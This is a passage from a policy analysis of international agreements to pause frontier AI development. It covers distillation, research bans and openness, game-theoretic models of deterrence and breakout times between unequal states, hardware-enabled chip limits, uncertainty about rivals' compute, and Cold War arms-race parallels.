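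Other sources give distillation more credit. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds a deliberate effort in the Chinese research literature to copy step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive capability to build. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes that this is still true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

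Epoch AI takes a middle position, estimating that distillation could cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy, since the savings vary greatly between tests. Epoch AI's estimate is still the most plausible, because it fits both the heavy use that Anthropic recorded and the need for reinforcement learning that the sceptics describe.

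A several-fold saving would matter a great deal in a breakout that aimed to match a paused rival, but much less in a race to a system that nobody had built, since there would be no stronger model to learn from. In an open breakout, American companies would also cut off the offender's accounts. That would slow a Chinese breakout considerably if the security agencies are right, but hardly at all if the sceptics are.

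### Restricting research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would ban research that makes general AI more capable, because a cap on chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The 16 unmonitored chips would at first need about five years to reach the draft's ceiling. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 22 days after four years of such gains. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and governments could not acceptably monitor them all.

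Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If A made a discovery of that size in secret, its breakout time would fall from 289 days to 40. Other governments, which would otherwise have had 199 days to spare, would be 50 days late.

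To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The treaty would allow medium-sized training runs, and inspectors would check that these used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

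The chip cap would help enforce the ban, since researchers who need large experiments would have to run them where inspectors could see. A small state team that worked mainly on theory, or used only 16 chips, would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues themselves worry about new approaches to AI that need far less compute, which such a team could pursue.

Even a perfectly enforced ban would not make A and B equal. B could keep its better methods, while A could not legally do the research needed to catch up. The ban would stop the gap from growing but could preserve it for decades.

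### Publishing research

Plan A would do nearly the opposite. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, recommends making almost all AI research public immediately. Companies would train new models only in special research data centres, under American and Chinese monitoring. Anyone could read the code, follow the experiments or buy computing time there. Weights, some training data and a little other sensitive information would stay inside, protected partly by a limit of about one megabyte per second on all outgoing data.

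That limit would slow theft but could not prevent it on its own. A thief using the whole connection could send out a model the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each) in about a month. The thief would have to disguise the model, however, because a public database would record all outgoing data.

Openness would make cheating inside these centres harder, since a defector would have to fool the public and rival companies as well as a few government auditors. It would also weaken the incentive to race for better algorithms, because competitors would see each new algorithm immediately.

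The drawback is that secret projects could read the same research. The AI Futures Project compares its proposal, full openness, with two more secretive ones. Under "filtered transparency", researchers could come and go, but auditors would release only redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", researchers would have to live on site without outside contact, since people can memorize many algorithms. The project guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security, though it calls these figures very rough.

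For example, suppose that methods improve threefold a year for two years and that a 67% leak gives a hidden project 67% of that progress. With 10,000 chips and the original methods, the project would need 7.9 years to complete its breakout.

| Policy | Progress leaked | Hidden project's breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Full openness | 67% | 1.8 years |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 2.8 years |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 5.8 years |
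| Effective research ban | No new progress | 7.9 years |

The same reasoning applies to A and B. If openness gave A 67% of B's one-year lead in methods, A's breakout time would fall from 289 days to 139, much closer to B's 96. But B could still break out just as quickly, and other governments would have only 49 days to spare against A instead of 199.

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* accepts that openness would help hidden projects, but treats bad regulation as the greater danger and expects public scrutiny to improve regulation. To leave fewer new algorithms to leak, the AI Futures Project mainly proposes that governments slow algorithmic research and let AI improve mostly through larger training runs, which a hidden project could not copy without the chips. Governments would also favour advances that are hard to transfer, such as very large datasets. In the project's scenario, a secret project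 has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has roughly 200 million in early 2029 and uses half of them for AI research.

The table supports this reply. If methods improved only 1.5-fold over the two years instead of ninefold, a hidden project would still need about six years under full openness. The reply is weaker against a sudden discovery. An advance as large as the transformer, once published, would cut the hidden project's breakout time from 7.9 years to 1.1, and no government could withdraw it. The Plan A researchers disagreed about how covert projects would fare, and *Additional research for Plan A* says they remain substantially uncertain.

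Growth through compute keeps hidden projects far behind, but it also adds to the declared chips that a government could seize in an open breakout, which is the danger Forethought identified in Plan A. A research ban combined with a fixed stock of chips would avoid that build-up but give up most of the improvement in AI that Plan A is meant to allow.

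## Is an agreement stable when one party needs weeks and another years?

Suppose one party could break out in a month and another would need two years. The fast party would be strongly tempted to cheat, because it might finish before anyone noticed. The slow party has reason to fear this. It could threaten to leave the agreement and resume its own programme, but that may not undo the harm, because a rival that has already finished would lose little when the slow party began two years of work.

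An agreement is stable if neither party would gain by cheating while the other complies, and if both prefer the agreement, including the cost of monitoring it, to having none. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of being caught deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, and military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or to go beyond it. Four decades later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, still considered what happens after detection the fundamental question of compliance. For an AI pause, the simplest way to restore the situation without an agreement is to resume development, and Gan builds a formal model around that response.

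### Four outcomes

In the model, a leader and a follower each choose whether to pause or to advance in secret. Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving. Controlling advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance.

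| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and nobody answers | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever the other does. If the rival pauses, advancing gives a country a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, 1.0 instead of 0.6. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

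### Deterrence and willingness to pay

Monitoring changes the choice by making it possible to catch a cheat in time. Let m be the average rate, per month, at which inspectors would discover a breakout, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that they discover it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts, both race, and the cheat gets 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

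2.5 ≥ e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0.

Rearranging this gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ 0.383 / w.

The constant 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, where 2.2 is what a party that cheats loses by being caught and 1.5 is what cooperation is worth compared with a race.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Gan assumes that it costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so

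m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556,

which is about one discovery every 18 months. The two conditions are compatible only if the response window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, the monitoring that would deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

With a window of 12 months, a detection rate of only 0.0319 per month is enough for deterrence. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and would have a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. This deters cheating because, compared with complying, a party gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully but loses 1.5 if it is caught in time.

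This may do little to reassure a government that fears its rival. At the minimum rate, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, so the government's safety depends on its rival making the same calculation and reaching the same answer. Holding the chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window would require a rate of 0.192, about three and a half times what the parties would pay for. Even then the agreement could fail, because racing remains an equilibrium of the game. If each side expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best reply.

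### One month against two years

Gan does not calculate the case of weeks against years, but the formula covers it. If a response takes no time, each party's window equals its breakout time, taken here as one month for the fast party and 24 months for the slow one. Deterring the slow party then requires a rate of 0.016, which is well below the highest rate both parties would accept, but deterring the fast one requires 0.383, about seven times that maximum. At the higher rate, the burden on each party would be 10.3, compared with a gain of 1.5 from the agreement.

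If the parties bought as much monitoring as they could afford, inspectors would catch a breakout by the slow party 74% of the time and one by the fast party 5% of the time. Cheating would then be worth 1.6 to the slow party and 3.1 to the fast one, compared with 2.5 for complying, so only the fast party would break the agreement.

Inspectors could watch the fast party more closely than the slow one, but that would not save enough. If the cost divides evenly between watching one country and watching the other, watching each only as closely as necessary would cut the total cost from 10.3 to 5.4, still more than three times the gain. The agreement would then only break even if the unit cost of monitoring fell from 27 to about 7.5, or to about 3.9 if inspectors had to watch both parties equally closely.

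The earlier example of a forbidden 10^29 FLOP run is milder, with the United States needing 78 days and China 803. An immediate response would leave a window of about 2.6 months against an American breakout, and deterrence would require 2.7 times the affordable rate. If the response took 30 days, deterrence would require more than four times the affordable rate.

The shorter window decides the result, and the longer one hardly matters. Some other pairs make this clearer:

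| Faster party's window | Slower party's window | Rate needed per month | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 8 months | 96 months | 0.048 | Yes |
| 1 month | 24 months | 0.383 | No |
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.383 | No |

Making the margins equal and making them long are therefore separate goals. Giving the slow party enough chips to break out in a month as well would equalize the margins without making the agreement easier to monitor. Slowing the fast party to eight months would make the agreement feasible to monitor, even if the slow party then needed eight years. Equality may still matter to the governments that have to sign, but it does not deter cheating in this formula.

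### How much depends on the chosen payoffs?

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so the critical window of 6.89 months is an illustration. A one-month window is about seven times shorter than that, so it would still be too short under some other values. If both countries did the same verified safety research during the pause, Gan's simulations suggest that the catastrophe risk under cooperation might fall from 10% to 6.8%, which would shorten the critical window to 5.44 months. Even if cooperation carried no risk, the same formula would give a critical window of about three months, and a one-month window would still be far too short.

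The value of control matters more. If it were 2 instead of 4, a successful breakout would be worth 1.6, the same as cooperation, and neither government would need to be deterred. If it were 8, the critical window would lengthen to about nine months. An agreement between two governments could therefore be stable or unstable with the same chips and inspectors, depending on how much they think they would gain by winning.

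The two parties may also expect to do unequally well in a race. Gan's main example assumes that each side would get half of the control, whether they race or keep the agreement. If the leader would get 60% instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, and the critical window rises from 6.89 to 11.15 months. Other things being equal, a follower that expects to lose the race is harder to keep in the agreement.

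Several simplifications make the result too optimistic. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real inspectors would raise false alarms and governments would dispute the evidence. The model counts the resources that monitoring uses, but not the military or commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. Other simplifications make the result too pessimistic. The game covers a single round of decisions, but governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by cheating once. The example also gives the fast and slow parties the same chance of discovery per month, but a party that finishes in weeks probably uses a great many chips at once, which might make its breakout easier to see.

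### Why a stronger follower leaves less time

The windows so far have been assumptions, but Gan derives one of them, the time a follower would need to catch up with a leader that has paused. In the model, a follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (10.6% in the main example), so it contributes less as the gap shrinks.

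In a simplified case, suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader pauses and is advancing fast enough to close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed. Diffusion supplies 80% of that speed and the follower's own research supplies 20%. Diffusion weakens in proportion to the remaining gap, so the follower moves at 60% of its original speed when half the gap is left and at little more than 20% near the end. It takes about 12 months to catch up. A follower that started at the same speed but relied wholly on its own research would not slow down and would catch up in six months.

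The general formula, if the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. In the simplified case, u is 4 and δ is 0.133.

A follower with more compute does more of its own research, so it slows down less. Gan compares five followers, all six months behind. The compute column below converts each follower's research capacity into compute, using the model's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research.

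| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Progress from diffusion at the start | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months |

With a critical window of 6.89 months, the leader can safely pause alongside the three weaker followers but not the two stronger ones, which runs against the intuition that an agreement between similar countries should be easier. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the weakest follower. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the leader could safely pause alongside any of the five.

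The main example resembles the United States and China less closely than it first appears. Its lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. Both figures are judgements, and the 81% share of diffusion is derived from them, not measured. To fit them, Gan has to give the follower as much research capacity as 1.7% of the leader's compute would provide. Estimates of China's actual share range from about 6% for training compute to 14% for all the compute it can use. If Chinese researchers get as much from each chip as American ones do, the table implies a catch-up time of roughly eight or nine months. That is long enough to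 pass the test, but a two-month response would raise the required catch-up time to 8.89 months and use up nearly all the slack.

A lead in capability can make up for a rival's strength in compute. Without diffusion, a follower with as much compute as the leader would have to start 11.6 months behind to leave the critical window open. The required gap falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter.

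All these figures describe the danger that the follower poses to the leader. When one party needs weeks and another years, the danger that the leader poses to the follower is at least as important, since the party with far more chips is likely to be the leader. A wide gap in compute protects the leader from being overtaken but does not protect the follower. In the main example, Gan assumes a 12-month window for the leader rather than deriving it. If the leader could gain a decisive advantage in one month, the agreement would fail however slow the follower was.

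The model may also overstate the danger from the follower, because it treats a temporary lead as decisive. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research proceeds at only 13% of the leader's pace. If only reaching the most advanced AI first counts, the follower's breakout in the earlier simulation therefore achieves nothing, and the parties would need no monitoring to deter it.

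### Parties at the same level

When two countries have equally capable AI, overtaking is a useless test of a breakout's success, because the country that cheats moves ahead on the first day, when its lead still gives it little advantage. By that test, the other country would have no time to respond, no amount of monitoring would be enough, and equals could never make an agreement. Gan instead asks how long a lead has to be before it is decisive.

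Suppose both countries pause at the same level with the same compute, and a breakout succeeds once it has covered the progress that full-speed development would make in some number of months. At the start of the pause, that number is also the response window. If six months of progress are decisive, the window is shorter than 6.89 months and the agreement cannot begin. If nine or 12 months are necessary, it can. (The window then shrinks as chips accumulate during the pause, so an agreement that starts well may not stay affordable.)

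Whether two parties with equal compute and capability can make an agreement depends on a military and political judgement about what further AI progress would make possible. A government that expects six months of progress to bring a crippling cyberattack will want far more monitoring than one that expects only better products. Counting chips or comparing the parties' breakout times therefore can't settle whether they can make an agreement.

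A second model, with a different setup, gives a similar result for near equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose to race to superintelligence or pause work on it. Racing is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and how certain the states are that they can build it.

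Both states race when they are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. Two other cases fall between these extremes. In the first, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust, each state prefers to pause if the other does, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In the second, which they call Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the frontrunner's caution gives it a small chance to get ahead.

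Subversion shows why the slower party might be the one to cheat. Even with a long breakout time, a laggard may have the stronger motive because it expects to lose under the present ranking. But Roussel and colleagues include no inspectors and no delay before a response, so their model can be used to study who would want to race, but not whether monitoring could stop them. In Gan's model, a laggard that needs two years is easy to deter if its rival is watching and can restart. Near parity is dangerous in both models, because the temptation to sprint is greatest there in Roussel and colleagues' model and the time to respond is shortest there in Gan's. Neither model draws on evidence from actual AI agreements, since there are none.

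### Would the slow party resume?

Deterrence fails if the injured party would not carry out its threat to restart development. In Gan's example, once that party discovers a breakout, restarting leads to a race worth 1.0 to it, while continuing to wait is worth 0.6. Restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in expected losses from a more dangerous race. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined 0.8 in costs and losses, so the threat is credible.

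This calculation gives the injured party an even chance in the race that follows, no matter how slow it is or how long the other party has been cheating. An even chance is implausible for a country that needs two years against a rival that needs a month. If its share of control after a late restart is one third instead of half, and the other numbers stay the same, restarting is worth the same as waiting. Below one third, the slow party does better to wait, accepting defeat and saving the cost of racing.

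| Slow party's share after restarting | Its payoff from restarting | Fast party's payoff if caught | Rate needed with a one-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Just over 33% | Just over 0.6 | Just under 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.3, so it waits | 3.2 | None is enough |

In the last row, the fast party would cheat even if inspectors discovered every breakout on the first day, because discovery would do it no harm. Better inspection therefore cannot fix the problem. The parties would need a response that the slow party could carry out despite being weaker, such as joint sanctions, help from third countries, or an attack on the offender's data centres, though an attack would have its own dangers.

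The threat to restart development can also lack credibility in an even race, if the race is dangerous enough. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the risk of AI permanently taking power from humans at 75% for full-speed development. With that figure, Gan's simulation gives an 80% chance of catastrophe when both countries race from the start, compared with 2.3% if they first complete a 36-month pause. At 80%, the control that a country recovers by restarting is worth only 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 it loses by developing AI. The country would rather wait, and because its rival knows this, no monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only 6.1 months into the pause, once safety research has made a race more survivable.

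If full-speed development carries a risk of only 25%, restarting is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the parties will pay less for monitoring. At the usual cost of monitoring, the agreement is barely worthwhile even at the beginning. Deterrence by restarting therefore works best in a middle range of risk, where a race is bad enough to be worth avoiding but not so bad that nobody would start one. Governments that accept the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that anyone's superintelligence would probably kill everyone fall outside that range. Building it in response to a violation would make their own position worse, which helps explain why the institute's draft treaty relies on sanctions and on disrupting the offender's project rather than on a threat to restart.

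The terms of the treaty can also slow a response. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a party be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is as long as the fastest frontier data centre to date took to build. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and began building, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months would be fairly short by diplomatic standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

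The same notice clause could do harm if it also applied when a member cheats. If the injured party had to wait out its notice before restarting, its response time would grow by four months, and by Gan's numbers the shortest tolerable breakout time would rise from 6.89 months to 10.89. An agreement could avoid this by letting a party resume at once after a confirmed violation. The notice period would protect the slow party only if the fast one honoured it, which would mean giving four months' warning of a breakout that takes one month. Finke assumes that little besides reputation would hold a great power to its commitments, and a government about to gain a decisive advantage may not care much about its reputation.

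Under Plan A, each side would keep a reserve of chips to fall back on if the deal collapsed and the larger stock was destroyed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests dividing these reserves in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. That would deny a cheat the chips that both sides had accumulated since. But even if the slow party restarted promptly, it would return to the weaker position it held when it entered the agreement.

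### When enforcement fails on one side

The parties could build the rules into the chips instead of watching for violations and threatening to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines AI chips that carry a tamper-resistant security processor. In a verification agreement, the processor provides other governments with proof of what the chip has been doing, but each government can still break the rules. In a ruleset agreement, the processor blocks forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size, and no government can change the rules alone.

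Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simpler model than Gan's. Cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the party that defects first can expect

1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning.

This is less than 1, and the agreement is stable, as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. The limit is sensitive to the value of winning, and falls to 56% if that value is 2.

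Roughly equal parties each have a chance of winning well below the 74% threshold. But a party that needs weeks while its rival needs years might be almost certain to win, which would make defecting worth about 1.35, compared with 1 for the agreement. Only a risk of catastrophe above one third would deter it. Even persuading it to join could be hard. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still sign, but under their central values racing is worth 1.08 to that country, slightly more than the agreement. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the weaker party offered concessions. They also concede that states would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more attractive than it is in their model.

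Aarne and Petrie conclude that in most circumstances a verification agreement is more stable than a ruleset, even though a ruleset prevents violations and verification only reveals them. Their reason is that enforcement can fail on one side only. Suppose a government secretly finds a way to disable the restrictions on its own chips. It can start forbidden training at once, while its rival's chips remain restricted. Even after the rival finds out, it must work out how to free its own chips before it can respond. Under a verification agreement, the rival can abandon the rules as soon as it discovers the cheating, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning closer to one half.

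A ruleset adds to the victim's response time. If the victim needed two months to unlock its chips, the shortest tolerable breakout time in Gan's example would rise from 6.89 months to 8.89. A breakout that took one month would finish before the victim could respond.

That argument is persuasive for parties of similar strength but weaker for very unequal ones. The slow party gains little from being free to respond at once if it still has two years of work ahead. It needs its rival to be slowed down, and the locks would do that for as long as they held. A fast party could no longer turn all its chips to a forbidden run overnight. It would have to tamper with them physically, a few at a time, or manufacture new chips without the locks, and either would give others a chance to notice. Aarne and Petrie themselves make an exception for cases in which breaking the rules at scale for a short time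 would be decisive, though in 2025 they doubted that a few hours could be enough.

Stability then depends on how the locks fail. Physical tampering is slow, but a software flaw could let the fast party unlock all its chips at once and return to a breakout time of weeks, while the slow party's chips stayed locked. The update procedure could make this worse, because in the basic design that Aarne and Petrie describe, every major government must sign an update, so the fast party could veto one that would unlock the slow party's chips. The existing software would also expire after a few months unless enough governments extended it. If the fast party's signature were needed for that too, it could shut down the slow party's chips by refusing to sign. Letting a single government extend the software would prevent the shutdown but leave the old restrictions in place. Letting each government unlock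 its own chips would remove those restrictions for the slow party, but it would also give the fast party an easy way out of the agreement.

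## What if neither side knows the other's breakout time?

Governments would have to judge an agreement from estimates, and a cautious government plans for the worst case. It assumes the shortest credible breakout time for its rival and the longest for itself. If both sides plan this way, each can conclude that it is far behind even when their breakout times are equal.

Suppose A and B each have 100,000 chips and would need 289 days to complete the forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP. A cannot rule out that B has hidden another 100,000 chips, or that B's secret training methods need only half as many operations. If both were true, B would need 72 days. A also knows how often its own large runs fail, so it allows for doing the whole run twice, which would take 579 days. A therefore plans as though B were eight times as fast as itself, and B has the same doubts about A.

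Suppose each side needs 289 days to break out, but the other fears it needs only 72. If detection and response take 90 days, each side's true margin against the other is 199 days, but the margin it fears is minus 18. In Gan's model, an immediate response to a 289-day breakout leaves a window of about nine and a half months, long enough for affordable monitoring to deter cheating. A 72-day breakout leaves 2.4 months, and deterrence would take nearly three times as much monitoring as the parties would pay for. Because they fear the shorter breakout, the parties might reject an agreement that would have worked.

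A is less likely to cheat because it pessimistically expects its own breakout to take 579 days. But B cannot see that estimate and has to plan for A breaking out in 72 days. Either side might start a small secret project as insurance, and if the other side discovered it, the project would seem to confirm that side's fears.

Real estimates can be just as wide. If China gathered all its smuggled chips at one site, they would complete the run in 100 days at the low end of Epoch AI's range for the number of chips, and in 18 days at the high end. A response that took 90 days would therefore come ten days before the run finished or 72 days after. The chips are probably spread among many buyers, but a government planning for the worst might not rely on that.

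### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Two formal models suggest that the obvious remedy, having the parties tell each other what they have, can backfire. Both describe a race without any agreement, in which competitors can go faster by taking less care, and the danger is an accident that harms everyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, capability minus s, builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

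With two teams, the equilibrium safety level depends on what they know (in each case it cannot exceed 1):

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both choose µ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x / (1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses Δ / e.

The formulas for the total risk of disaster then give these results:

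| Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest throughout, but governments can hardly choose it because they know at least roughly what capabilities they have. In practice, they choose between the last two columns. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, however capable both are. Publication therefore reduces the danger only when enmity is moderate and skill matters relatively little.

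In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 30. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous above it.

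Publishing breakout times has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In a race that depends largely on luck, the first effect is stronger because cutting corners gains little. In a decisive race, the second effect can be stronger.

The calming effect of a wide gap also has limits. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A bitter rival could therefore become more reckless if it saw proof that it was far behind.

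If breaking out of an AI agreement takes one training run of known size, the party with more usable chips finishes first. Luck matters more if the breakout needs new discoveries. Publishing capabilities is therefore most dangerous when the parties are hostile, nearly equal, and both one training run of known size away from the forbidden system.

An agreement also changes what governments can do with information. In both models, a state that learns about its rival can only adjust how recklessly it races. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to later research, but note that under an agreement, information could let states make their restraint depend on each other's behaviour. This is a reason to publish what a party is doing, which lets others respond to a violation, rather than how fast it could go, which may frighten or tempt them.

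### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade. The Soviets built far fewer, and photographs from U-2 spy planes helped end the scare.

The error over missiles was larger. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four.

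Khrushchev had hoped that the United States would give up the race if it seemed too far behind to catch up. Instead, it built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race, but the later build-up does not fit this argument well. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, and it had built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Its mistaken belief that it was behind can help explain why the build-up began, but not why it continued.

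Accurate information can also start a race. In October 1957, the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union and the United States were close in space technology. The United States had given its own programme low priority, but it launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals to build their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

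### The chips that nobody can trace

Chips are easier to count than missiles were in 1957, because a few companies make them and most are in very large data centres. Under Plan A, inspectors would find these data centres by their size and power use, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate, based on these methods, that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

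In the running example, the large party has 800,000 chips, so the missing 1.5% is 12,000. This may alarm the medium party, since it equals 12% of that party's own stock, but 12,000 chips would take about 6.6 years to complete the forbidden run, or 2.2 years with methods three times as efficient. If the large party seized its declared chips instead, the run would take 36 days, and adding the hidden chips would save less than a day.

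A worldwide percentage can also hide a problem in one country. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, is about 1.6% of the roughly 42 million that the United States and China may have between them in late 2026, but it was about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Two governments could trace 98.5% of all chips and still badly misjudge one side's compute if that side had most of the missing chips.

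Estimates of what a hidden project could do are even less certain, and Plan A's researchers disagreed about them. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) says that further work could improve the analysis significantly. The team's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, but the range would widen to between 12 and 64.

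The hidden share is uncertain as well. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world has about 200 million H100e, as in the scenario, that is between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. A forbidden run of 10^29 FLOP would take 40 years on the smaller stock and less than three on the larger. A government planning for the worst would assume the shorter time, and also that some better algorithms had leaked.

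### What transparency costs

Inspectors could settle many of these doubts, but states often refuse inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn other things that would help their government in a conflict.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, and it has to be better if cheating would succeed sooner or shift the balance of power further. But the more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Past some point, it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if enough monitoring to deter cheating falls short of that point, so a party with a short breakout time is hard to include.

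Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, even if a cheating state could arm quickly and the other side could respond only slowly. The monitoring state would learn of a breakout at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal, and it could reward the other state for complying. Gan's result is less hopeful partly because monitoring is expensive in that model, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat its cost as negligible compared with the cost of arming.

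A weak state can have the most to hide. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

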